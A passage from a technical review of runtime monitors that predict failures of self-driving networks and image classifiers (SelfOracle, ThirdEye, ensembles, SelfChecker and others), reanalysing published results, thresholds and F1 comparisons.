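Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were normal, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The weather grew heavier and lighter over a minute, and the car drove at up to 30 miles an hour. After each misbehavior, the simulator put the car back on the road.

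The results count windows of time before a misbehavior rather than single images. Suppose the car crashes at frame 1,000. Frames 950 to 999 are the reaction period, the time a safety system would need to respond. The 30 frames before that, 920 to 949, form the anomalous window, and SelfOracle scores a true positive only if it raises an alarm there. The simulator recorded about 10 to 13 frames per second, so a successful alarm came roughly four to eight seconds before the crash.

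The evaluation also excludes the 60 frames after a crash, while the car recovers. A second crash at frame 1,100 wouldn't count, because its anomalous window would overlap this recovery period. This probably explains why the results cover only 526 of the dataset's 765 misbehaviors.

The table shows the main results. The last column is the false positive rate (FPR) in normal conditions, and the other figures come from the simulations with unfamiliar weather or light. The first monitor listed, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers.

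| Monitor and setting | Predicted, of 526 | False alarms | TPR | FPR | Precision | Normal FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 405 | 1,027 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 28.3% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 294 | 619 | 55.9% | 5.2% | 32.2% | 0.2% |
| Single-layer autoencoder, 5% | 381 | 898 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 29.8% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder, 5% | 19 | 79 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
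| DeepRoad, 5% | 172 | 1,246 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 5.4% |

The main result is the 77% in the first row. Even this version raised about five false alarms for every two correct ones, or roughly one false alarm per minute of driving in unfamiliar conditions. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the preprint, reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the published table gives 4.6% at that setting.

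SelfOracle's performance depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. The convolutional one caught only 19 misbehaviors, and it raised false alarms more often in sunshine than in bad weather. Fog and darkness remove detail, which may have made some unfamiliar images easier to reconstruct.

Stocco and colleagues also say that SelfOracle can predict misbehaviors up to six seconds ahead. They base this on a separate test in which lengthening the reaction period to as much as 60 frames only slightly reduced the area under the precision-recall curve. They warn that this may be partly because the weather on the tracks changes gradually. If it has been snowing heavily for ten seconds, an alarm six seconds before a crash may indicate only that it is snowing.

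DeepRoad, the method SelfOracle was compared with, also scores images by how unfamiliar they are. It runs each image through a network trained on ImageNet, reduces the resulting features to three numbers, and measures the distance to the training images. SelfOracle predicted more than twice as many misbehaviors and took about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 45 for DeepRoad. But Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version of DeepRoad because its code wasn't public, and they used a sample of only 3,000 training images for it to keep the computation manageable.

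The false alarm rates are harder to interpret. Stocco and colleagues assume that a false alarm starts the car's safety response, so they don't count further false alarms in the windows immediately after it. At the 1% setting, the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms, so its count of 16,242 normal windows should be complete. At the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder had only 7,622 normal windows without an alarm. It therefore seems to have been above its threshold in about 53% of the normal windows, rather than 11.9%. If so, the reported AUROC of 92.4% must also leave out the repeated alarms, since a monitor with a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 53% can't have an AUROC above about 88%.

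The reported rate is reasonable if one alarm ends the episode, for example because a human takes over for a while. But the evaluation keeps misbehaviors that follow a run of false alarms, so it treats the two kinds of window differently. With every window included, SelfOracle was above its threshold in 77% of the windows before a misbehavior and in about 53% of the others. The figures for DeepRoad are 33% and 28%. SelfOracle is still clearly better, but many of its alarms seem to have reflected the weather in general rather than a coming crash.

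These alarms also had no effect on the car, because Stocco and colleagues ran the monitors on recordings. The test therefore doesn't show how many crashes a timely response would have prevented.

### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but dangerous

The main objection to SelfOracle is that a network can handle unfamiliar inputs well, as Guérin and colleagues' brightened images illustrate. Stocco and colleagues themselves attribute the higher FPR in bad weather to this, since mild rain, snow or fog often caused no misbehavior.

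The opposite case is worse because it leads to missed failures. The autoencoder and the driving network share only their training images, so if a developer replaced a good driving network with a faulty one, SelfOracle would still give the same image the same score. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a faulty version of DAVE-2 reaches a right-hand bend on a sunny track and drives straight on. The reconstruction error exceeds the threshold only after the car has left the road, when the camera records something unfamiliar.

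Other traffic can also make a familiar scene dangerous. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to find near misses in simulated city drives. It then reruns those moments with small changes that might cause a collision. Foresee exposed 38% more failures than the same kind of search guided by SelfOracle, and 129% more than one that chose moments at random. These figures imply that the search guided by SelfOracle exposed about 66% more failures than the random one, so unfamiliar images were a useful sign of risk, though less useful than the movements of other road users.

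### ThirdEye

ThirdEye tries to predict failures by monitoring which parts of the image affect the steering. It computes an attention map, which shows how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. To get a cleaner map, it averages the results from 20 copies of the image with random noise added. On a normal road, the map is strongest along the edges of the lane, but before a failure, more of the attention may be spread over the background.

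ThirdEye can score the maps by their average intensity, by how much they change from one frame to the next, or by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs them. It then fits a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving, as SelfOracle does.

The ThirdEye study used 349 failures of DAVE-2 from three groups of simulations. The first group had the extreme weather and light from the original SelfOracle tests, and the second had milder weather without the changes in light. In the third, 20 faulty versions of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. A program had created them by introducing realistic mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data. These faulty versions caused 66% of the failures.

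To compare the monitors, Stocco and colleagues used F3, a version of F1 that gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

A monitor can get a fairly high F3 despite many false alarms. If 10% of the windows preceded a failure, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would have an F3 of 53%.

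The version of ThirdEye that measures changes between maps had an average F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. On the faulty networks, it caught practically every failure, while SelfOracle caught 74%. SelfOracle's TPR on those networks rose from 54% in the third-last second before a failure to 97% in the last second. This fits the example of the missed bend, because the images become less familiar as the car drifts away from its usual position.

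However, part of ThirdEye's lead seems to come from a mistake. In extreme weather, the paper gives SelfOracle a precision of 23%, a TPR of 87% and an F3 of 33%, but that precision and TPR give an F3 of about 68%. Correcting this raises SelfOracle's average from 57% to 69% and reduces ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to 16.

### Ensembles of driving networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used the same three groups of simulations to test Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Both methods work for steering angles as well as classes, and for angles the score is their variance. If five networks output angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they output −8, 2, 2, 2 and 12 degrees, the average is the same but the variance is 40, which suggests that the average is unreliable.

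The table gives each monitor's F3 in percent, averaged over the last three seconds before a failure. The first two columns come from the ThirdEye paper, with the corrected figures for SelfOracle in brackets. The other columns come from Grewal and colleagues.

| Simulations | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | ThirdEye, 2024 | Dropout, 32 runs | 5 networks | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
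| Extreme weather | 33 (68) | 80 | 92 | 66 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| Milder weather | 69 | 80 | 76 | 47 | 67 | 89 | 90 |
| Faulty networks | 69 | 96 | 57 | 84 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Average | 57 (69) | 85 | 75 | 66 | 76 | 90 | 94 |

The ensembles had the best averages, and even five networks were enough for 90%. Five networks were also faster than SelfOracle, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image instead of 12.8. DAVE-2 is very small by current standards, at about 4.7 megabytes, so running several copies takes little compute. This wouldn't be true of a driving model with billions of parameters.

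In tests by Grewal and colleagues, the ensemble of 50 networks beat SelfOracle and ThirdEye in all conditions. They draw the same conclusion about ensembles in general, but in extreme weather the ensembles of five and ten both scored 87% with 42% precision, while SelfOracle scored 92% with 72% precision. An input monitor can therefore still be a good choice when the danger comes from large changes in weather or light.

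Of the two older monitors, ThirdEye did better in the 2022 study, even after the correction, but SelfOracle did better in the 2024 study. For the later study, Grewal and colleagues changed the length of the windows to match each recording's actual frame rate, and they say this changed both monitors' results. They also chose a new threshold for SelfOracle, at an expected false alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%. ThirdEye kept its 5% threshold, so the new windows probably explain most of its worse results. Because the results depend this much on how researchers divide up the recordings, they are weak evidence for either monitor.

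The choice of thresholds also favored the new methods somewhat. For every monitor, Grewal and colleagues reported the threshold that worked best on the test failures, which a developer couldn't know in advance. They also selected the best of 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye had one configuration each.

Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 for the ensembles and kept only those that could drive several laps without a misbehavior. But the failures in the faulty-network experiment came from existing recordings in which other, faulty networks were driving. The ensembles therefore seem to have measured how much the healthy networks' steering angles differed on the recorded images, not how uncertain the faulty network was. In this experiment they were effectively input monitors too, but built from networks trained to drive. An image of a car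 heading toward the edge of a sunny road may be easy to reconstruct even though several healthy networks predict different steering angles for it.

### Comparing the input with the network's answer

A monitor can also check the driving network's answer without examining its inner layers. MarMot, by Ayerdi and colleagues, runs the network a second time on a slightly altered image and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, if MarMot flips the image from left to right, the steering angle should change sign. A network that outputs 5 degrees for the original and −3 for the mirror image gets an uncertainty score of 2, because the second answer should have been −5. Other alterations darken or blur the image, add noise or increase the contrast, none of which should change the angle much.

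Because the score depends on the network's own answers, MarMot can detect a faulty network on a familiar road. Ayerdi and colleagues tested it on a small physical car and in simulation. On the physical car, it detected up to 100% of the anomalies caused by faulty networks and up to 65% of those caused by outside conditions such as fog. In simulation, it detected up to 88% and 54%, respectively. Overall, MarMot matched or outperformed SelfOracle, ensembles and dropout.

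More recent evidence also suggests that a monitor doesn't always need the network's inner layers. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested ways to predict when the driving planner VAD would plan a poor path. A monitor trained on the planner's inner features predicted failures with an AUROC of 86.8%. One that used only the car's current motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 92.4%, and adding the inner features gave no statistically clear improvement. This weakens the argument for ThirdEye, which is that SelfOracle misses failures because it has no access to the network's internal state. The planned path may supply much of the information SelfOracle lacks.

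The difference between judging the image and judging the answer is especially clear in a test of a newer kind of driving model. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. It takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of the planned maneuver, and then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Their own monitor checks whether the path matches the explanation. For example, it raises an alarm if the explanation describes a lane change to the left but the path stays in the lane. In the strongest version, a language model receives the path's position relative to the lane and rates the match from 1 to 5.

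Yu and colleagues used SelfOracle as one of two simple baselines. They trained its autoencoders on 125,969 images from 630 ordinary scenes and set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. The other baseline raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. The main test used 100 plans, nine of which human annotators had judged unsafe. A second set contained 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes.

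| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 | Unsafe plans flagged in second set, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, single-layer autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second distance | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Text and path, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |

The single-layer version of SelfOracle raised nearly as many false alarms as the monitor in the last row but caught fewer than half as many unsafe plans. A monitor that flagged plans at random at the same false alarm rate would catch three or more of the nine unsafe plans about one time in five. The variational version, which did best in the original tests, caught none of them.

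This is a much harder test for SelfOracle than the one in 2020. The test evaluates each plan separately rather than a window before a crash, and the danger often comes from the plan rather than the scene. If the model plans to turn left into the curb on an ordinary street, the camera image is the same as it would be for a safe plan, so SelfOracle's score is also the same.

The comparison also favors the text-based monitor because the 100 plans include only those whose explanations the annotators had found accurate, safe and logical, which excluded eight other unsafe plans. Yu and colleagues note that SelfOracle might do better in its original setting, and that stronger scene monitors might catch more unsafe plans than either baseline. The simulator, which rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives, may even have helped SelfOracle a little. Its images become distorted when the car leaves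 the recorded path, so a high reconstruction error may sometimes reflect a flaw in the simulated image.

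## What the 2021 side-by-side test of four methods found

The original papers on SelfOracle, DISSECTOR and ConfidNet tested the methods mostly on different networks and with different measures. When Xiao and colleagues introduced SelfChecker in 2021, they ran all four methods on the same image classifiers. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) cites the results as one reason for leaving the three older methods out of its own comparison.

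Xiao and colleagues used four image sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three architectures (the 8-layer ConvNet, the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 20-layer ResNet-20). They left out ResNet-20 on MNIST and the ConvNet on CIFAR-100, partly to save space, which left ten pairs of dataset and classifier. Each pair had 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. They say they ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

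| Method | Average F1 | Average TPR | Average FPR | Errors caught, of 12,214 | False alarms, on 87,786 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 68.07% | 60.56% | 2.0% | 8,394 | 1,535 |
| ConfidNet | 59.30% | 54.30% | 4.0% | 7,365 | 2,949 |
| DISSECTOR | 57.83% | 60.13% | 7.7% | 8,235 | 5,915 |
| SelfOracle | 10.25% | 10.65% | 5.3% | 1,125 | 4,547 |

The last two columns are totals calculated from the published rates. SelfChecker had the highest F1 on all ten pairs. It caught only slightly more errors than DISSECTOR, but DISSECTOR raised almost four times as many false alarms.

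The next table shows five of the ten pairs. Each cell gives F1 in percent, followed by the number of errors caught and the number of false alarms.

| Data and classifier | Errors | SelfOracle | DISSECTOR | ConfidNet | SelfChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 64 | 4.69 (12 / 436) | 61.42 (39 / 24) | 48.45 (39 / 58) | 62.99 (40 / 23) |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 787 | 10.89 (75 / 516) | 48.92 (375 / 371) | 51.99 (300 / 67) | 56.33 (327 / 47) |
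| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,955 | 8.26 (98 / 319) | 60.86 (1,201 / 791) | 69.73 (1,145 / 184) | 72.69 (1,210 / 164) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 783 | 8.36 (50 / 363) | 52.10 (421 / 412) | 48.29 (338 / 279) | 60.50 (386 / 107) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 3,048 | 17.49 (343 / 531) | 66.96 (2,291 / 1,504) | 63.67 (1,864 / 943) | 82.14 (2,468 / 493) |

ConfidNet and DISSECTOR nearly tied for second place, with ConfidNet ahead on six pairs and behind on four. When Xiao and colleagues added the two missing pairs in their 2022 extension, ConfidNet's lead in average F1 fell from 1.5 points to about half a point.

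SelfChecker's weakest result also came from one of the added pairs, the ConvNet on CIFAR-100. The ConvNet classified only 44% of the test images correctly. SelfChecker's alarm method caught 5,166 of the 5,596 errors but raised false alarms on 2,134 of the 4,404 correct answers. DISSECTOR caught 4,096 errors with 818 false alarms. SelfChecker still had the higher F1, 80.12% against 77.94%, although DISSECTOR made the correct decision on about 250 more images.

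### Unequal tuning

The four methods did not have an equal chance to score well on F1. For ConfidNet and DISSECTOR, Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation images. SelfChecker always uses a majority vote, but its layers are also selected to maximize F1, separately for each predicted label. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, this meant choosing among 65,535 layer combinations for each of the 100 labels, while ConfidNet had one threshold for all of them. SelfOracle was not tuned for F1, and its threshold stayed at 0.05, which aims for false alarms on 5% of familiar images.

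This setting made SelfOracle's F1 lower than it needed to be. A monitor that flagged every image would average an F1 of 20.2% over the same ten pairs. Tuning the threshold for F1 should therefore have roughly doubled SelfOracle's score, even if the best threshold simply flagged every image.

Thresholds can't explain the whole result, though. On all ten pairs, SelfOracle and ConfidNet both caught fewer errors than SelfChecker and raised more false alarms. A looser threshold would have added false alarms and a stricter one would have caught even fewer errors, so neither monitor could have matched SelfChecker's TPR at SelfChecker's FPR. The same is true of DISSECTOR on six pairs. On the other four, DISSECTOR caught more errors than SelfChecker but also raised more false alarms, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

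### The missing softmax row

The comparison leaves out the MSP with a tuned threshold, so it doesn't show whether any of the four methods beats the classifier's own probabilities. Xiao and colleagues considered softmax probabilities unreliable because many errors have a high MSP. They also left out temperature scaling because, like Corbière and colleagues, they mistakenly thought it couldn't separate errors from correct answers any better. Even if temperature scaling couldn't help, the comparison should still have included the unscaled MSP.

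Results from Corbière and colleagues allow a rough estimate of one missing entry, the MSP's F1 on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. Their network labeled 92.19% of the test images correctly, almost the same as the 92.17% in the 2021 test. At an FPR of 5%, the MSP caught 410 of the network's 781 errors and raised about 461 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 49.6%. In the 2021 test, ConfidNet scored 48.29% on this dataset and architecture, DISSECTOR 52.10% and SelfChecker 60.50%.

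The two VGG-16 networks have different weights and make different errors, so small differences between these figures mean little. But nobody chose the 5% rate to maximize F1, and a threshold tuned for F1 would probably do at least as well. The MSP might therefore have matched ConfidNet and DISSECTOR on this pair, though it is harder to say how close it would have come to SelfChecker.

### Forty errors against thirty-nine

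For the ConvNet on MNIST, SelfChecker has a TPR of 62.50% in the table and ConfidNet has 60.94%. This classifier made only 64 errors, so SelfChecker caught 40 of them and ConfidNet caught 39. DISSECTOR also caught 39 and raised 24 false alarms, compared with SelfChecker's 23. If the 64 errors are a random sample of the errors the classifier would make, a TPR near 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

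The F1 gap between SelfChecker and ConfidNet on this pair is much larger, at 14.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from 35 extra false alarms among 9,936 right answers. ConfidNet's threshold may have depended on only about 60 validation errors, so a slightly different validation set could have changed both the threshold and the F1.

This pair has the same weight in the averages as VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which made 3,321 errors. Leaving out both MNIST pairs changes SelfChecker's average F1 by less than 0.1 points, so its lead doesn't depend on them. But ConfidNet's lead over DISSECTOR grows from 1.5 to about 4.5 points.

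Xiao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between the three runs, and the table may not reflect any variation. All 120 percentages for the image classifiers match whole numbers of test images, with a single set of errors for each classifier. If the counts had differed between runs, many of the averages would include thirds of an image.

SelfChecker could plausibly give identical results on every run, because it has no randomly initialized network of its own to train. Pinconschi and colleagues also got the same results each time they ran it. But ConfidNet, DISSECTOR's sub-models and SelfOracle's autoencoder normally start from random weights, so retraining them should change at least a few alarms. The table probably describes one trained copy of each, and we can't tell whether another copy would have done noticeably better or worse.

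Pinconschi and colleagues also reran SelfChecker on the published ConvNet for CIFAR-10, with the same 1,955 errors. SelfChecker caught 1,251 errors instead of the original 1,210 and raised 239 false alarms instead of 164. Its F1 barely changed, from 72.69% to 72.63%, but its FPR rose from 2.04% to 2.97%. That is higher than ConfidNet's published 2.29%, so on these figures SelfChecker no longer beats ConfidNet on both TPR and FPR for this model and dataset.

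### Why the other methods did worse

Xiao and colleagues think SelfOracle did badly because it is designed for video, in which consecutive frames differ little. The test images had no sequence, so SelfOracle couldn't average its scores over several frames. But they tested the variational autoencoder version, which reconstructs one image at a time, as *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains. The sequence therefore matters only for the averaging.

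A better explanation is that SelfOracle looks for unfamiliar images, and these test images came from the same collections as the training images. Its score also doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. According to the published rates for CIFAR-10, SelfOracle raised 417 alarms for the ConvNet, 413 for VGG-16 and 421 for ResNet-20, although the ConvNet made about two and a half times as many errors as either of the others. The 417 alarms caught 98 of the ConvNet's errors, while 417 images picked at random would have included about 82.

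Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's weaker results to overfitting, because a trained classifier makes few errors on the training data from which ConfidNet has to learn. The results only partly support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet came within 3 points of SelfChecker's F1 for the ConvNet, which was the least accurate classifier and so probably made the most training errors. It was 12 points behind for VGG-16, but less than 4 points behind for ResNet-20, which was about as accurate as VGG-16. The largest gap was 18 points, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, although in Corbière and colleagues' experiments the CIFAR-100 classifier made more than three times as many training errors as the CIFAR-10 one. Xiao and colleagues don't report the training accuracies needed to settle the question.

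Xiao and colleagues may also have tested a weaker version of ConfidNet. They describe ConfidNet as a model trained on top of the classifier with the feature-extraction weights frozen. The full method then trains a separate copy of the encoder, a step that accounted for more than half of ConfidNet's improvement in AUPR-Error over the MSP on CIFAR-100. If they skipped this step, their results for ConfidNet are too low.

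Their main criticism of DISSECTOR is that it comes without an alarm threshold, and in 2022 they added that its results are sensitive to which threshold is chosen. The choice of threshold doesn't explain DISSECTOR's results on the six pairs where SelfChecker did better on both rates. For the ConvNet on CIFAR-10, the two monitors caught almost the same number of errors, but DISSECTOR raised 791 false alarms and SelfChecker raised 164. DISSECTOR must therefore have given many right answers lower scores than errors that SelfChecker could separate from them.

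Xiao and colleagues conclude more generally that the inner layers are important for detecting errors. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because SelfChecker also has its boosting step, which uses labeled validation images to learn which classes the classifier tends to confuse. The paper gives results without boosting for three of the ten pairs:

| Data and classifier | SelfChecker without boosting | SelfChecker | ConfidNet | DISSECTOR |
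|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 49.88% | 58.66% | 54.86% | 45.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 55.41% | 63.03% | 58.74% | 54.14% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 78.52% | 82.14% | 63.67% | 66.96% |

Without boosting, SelfChecker's F1 falls below ConfidNet's on both clothing classifiers, and its lead over DISSECTOR shrinks to between 1 and 4 points. On CIFAR-100 it stays well ahead of both methods. A similar correction for commonly confused classes might have helped ConfidNet or DISSECTOR too, but Xiao and colleagues didn't try one. Like SelfChecker, DISSECTOR uses the inner layers, but its average F1 was lower than that of ConfidNet, which uses only late features.

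### The two driving networks

Xiao and colleagues also compared SelfChecker with SelfOracle on recordings of two simulated self-driving networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. They left out ConfidNet and DISSECTOR, which need class probabilities. The counts below are numbers of frame windows, calculated from the published rates.

| Network and monitor | Misbehaviors predicted | False alarms | TPR | FPR | F1 |
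|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, SelfOracle | 156 of 203 | 313 | 76.85% | 7.29% | 46.43% |
| DAVE-2, SelfChecker | 201 of 203 | 402 | 99.01% | 9.37% | 49.88% |
| Chauffeur, SelfOracle | 99 of 122 | 393 | 81.15% | 4.77% | 32.25% |
| Chauffeur, SelfChecker | 114 of 122 | 376 | 93.44% | 4.56% | 37.25% |

SelfOracle did far better here than on still images, and SelfChecker led it by only 3 to 5 points in F1. On DAVE-2, about one in three alarms from each monitor was correct, but SelfChecker missed only two misbehaviors while SelfOracle missed 47.

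SelfChecker again had more help from labeled data than SelfOracle, which learns only from images of normal driving. Xiao and colleagues compared the network's steering angles on the validation images with the recorded angles and labeled the images with unusually large errors as anomalies. They used these labels to turn the task into a two-class problem for SelfChecker.

The comparison also depends on the choice of the variational autoencoder for SelfOracle. That version caught the most misbehaviors in SelfOracle's original test, but a version with a simpler autoencoder and a 1% threshold had an F1 of 38.5% on Chauffeur, slightly above SelfChecker's 37.25%. Picking the simpler version requires knowing the test results, so this isn't a fair win for SelfOracle. But SelfChecker's lead over the variational version is no larger than the difference between the two versions of SelfOracle.

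The false alarm rates also depend on how the evaluation treats repeated alarms. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* reported an FPR of 13.4% for SelfOracle on DAVE-2, nearly twice the 7.29% in the table, even though the number of false alarms was almost the same (304 in the original evaluation and 313 in the 2021 test). The original evaluation removed windows with repeated false alarms, which left 2,274 normal windows, while the 2021 rates imply about 4,290 normal windows. Xiao and colleagues seem to have put the removed windows back into the total without counting their alarms as false.

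### What the running times include

The table gives the average time in milliseconds to check one image.

| Classifier | Layers | ConfidNet | SelfOracle | SelfChecker | DISSECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 8 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 26.47 | 29.74 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 35.83 | 58.34 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 1.36 | 1.79 | 42.63 | 63.33 |
| Average | | 1.12 | 1.37 | 34.98 | 50.47 |

Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 50.47 milliseconds for DISSECTOR, about 9 to 15 times the 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues reported. Their figure is higher mainly because it includes the time needed to produce the sub-models' probabilities.

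But the 50 milliseconds may be due more to the software than to the method. For VGG-16, ConfidNet took about 1 millisecond to run both the classifier and a second network, so the classifier accounts for very little of DISSECTOR's 58 milliseconds. DISSECTOR's sub-models are very small, yet its time works out at 3.2 to 3.7 milliseconds per layer for all three classifiers, which looks like a fixed overhead for calling each sub-model separately. If so, running them together with the classifier could make DISSECTOR much faster.

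SelfChecker's time also depends on the machine and the software. When Pinconschi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 on a 48-core server, the run-time phase took about 1,353 seconds. For 10,000 test images, that is 135 milliseconds each, about five times the 2021 figure for the ConvNet. The preparation phase took another 32 minutes and used about 40 gigabytes of memory.

For the driving networks, SelfOracle took 43 to 46 milliseconds per check and SelfChecker took 63 to 68, because each check covered 32 frames. SelfOracle therefore took about 1.4 milliseconds per frame. A monitor running in a car could store the scores of earlier frames and process only the newest one, so its delay could be much shorter than the published time.

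## Whether F1 and alarm rates can be compared between classifiers

F1 depends on the classifier's error rate, which ranged from 0.64% to 33.21% across the ten classifiers in the 2021 test. Averaging F1 over these classifiers is a reasonable way to rank the four monitors, since all four were tested on the same ones. Comparing the F1 scores of monitors tested on different classifiers is much harder.

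Let $p$ be the classifier's error rate, $t$ the monitor's TPR and $f$ its FPR. Out of all inputs, a share $pt$ are errors that raise an alarm, $p(1-t)$ are errors that don't, and $(1-p)f$ are false alarms. Putting these shares into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2pt}{p(1+t) + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to a monitor that always has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2%. The counts are for 10,000 inputs.

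| Error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 if every input raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 of 5,000 | 100 | 96.8% | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 1,200 of 2,000 | 160 | 88.2% | 71.4% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 300 of 500 | 190 | 61.2% | 60.6% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 60 of 100 | 198 | 23.3% | 33.5% | 2.0% |

When the classifier's error rate drops from 20% to 1%, the monitor's F1 falls by more than half, although the monitor is just as good at telling errors from correct answers. The system would be far safer despite the lower F1, because the number of missed errors would fall from 800 to 40.

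### An alarm that is always on

The last column of the table sets both $t$ and $f$ to 1, which reduces the formula to $2p/(1+p)$. This is also the highest F1 expected from flagging inputs at random, because flagging a random share $q$ of them gives an F1 of about $2pq/(p+q)$, which increases with $q$ up to $q = 1$. Tuning a weak monitor for F1 can therefore produce one that rejects everything, as Dang and colleagues saw in 116 of their experiments.

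Pinconschi and colleagues found a real case of this when they adapted SelfChecker to tabular data. One small network, trained on bank-marketing data, was wrong on 538 of 1,058 test inputs, or 51%. SelfChecker flagged all 1,058 and got an F1 of 67.4%. Its average F1 in the 2021 test was almost the same, 68.07%, but there it caught about 60% of the errors with few false alarms.

A monitor that never raises an alarm is as uninformative as one that always does, but its F1 can be much lower. DeepInfer, a monitor that uses a network's weights to work out which conditions the network's inputs should satisfy, raised no alarms on a network trained on house prices, so its F1 was 0. That network was wrong on 72 of 146 inputs, so flagging every input would have given an F1 of 66%.

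An F1 score is easier to interpret next to the F1 that a monitor would get on the same classifier by flagging every input. In the 2021 test, SelfChecker scored 63% on the digits ConvNet, where flagging everything would score 1.3%, and 85% on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, where it would score 50%. SelfChecker's lower score is therefore much further above the baseline.

### Computing F1 at a common error rate

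*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) proposes computing precision and F1 as if every dataset had the same share of positive cases. This keeps the measured $t$ and $f$ in the formula above and replaces $p$ with a chosen reference rate. On card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the formula gave almost the same results as a slower method that repeatedly discards random examples until the data has the chosen ratio. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, uses the same correction.

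The correction helps, but the choice of reference error rate can change which score is higher. SelfChecker's published F1 for VGG-16 was 60.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on CIFAR-100. At an error rate of 20% for both, the scores would be 64.1% and 80.0%. At 5%, they would be 57.5% and 54.5%, which reverses the order. SelfChecker caught a much larger share of the errors on CIFAR-100, but its FPR there was 6.57%, compared with 1.16% on CIFAR-10, and a high FPR lowers F1 more when errors are rare.

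Siblini and colleagues recommend choosing a reference rate that suits the application rather than defaulting to 50%. They also compared how different metrics rank 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets. The metrics largely agreed on the fairly balanced datasets, which were the majority, but often disagreed about which model was best on the four datasets with under 1% positives. A monitor for an accurate classifier works with similarly imbalanced data, because its positives are the classifier's few errors.

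### Different classifiers make different errors

The formulas for TPR and FPR don't include the classifier's error rate, so these rates seem safer to compare than F1. But they depend on the threshold, so they are hard to compare when the FPRs differ.

Even when the FPRs match, a monitor can have a higher TPR simply because its classifier is worse. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors, all of them subtle, and the monitor catches 200, for a TPR of 40%. A worse classifier makes the same 500 errors plus 500 crude ones, and the monitor catches 475 of the crude ones. The TPR rises to 67.5%, although the number of missed errors also rises, from 300 to 325.

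Computing F1 at a common error rate doesn't make it comparable between classifiers. A classifier's error rate usually changes because someone has changed the classifier or the data, which changes the errors themselves too. The adjustment is better suited to problems like fraud detection, where the share of fraudulent payments can change from month to month while the frauds stay much the same.

### Swapping the positive class

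F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. In the 2021 test, ConfidNet had a TPR of 58.57% and an FPR of 2.29% on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, which made 1,955 errors on 10,000 images. These are the counts:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,145 | 184 |
| No alarm | 810 | 7,861 |

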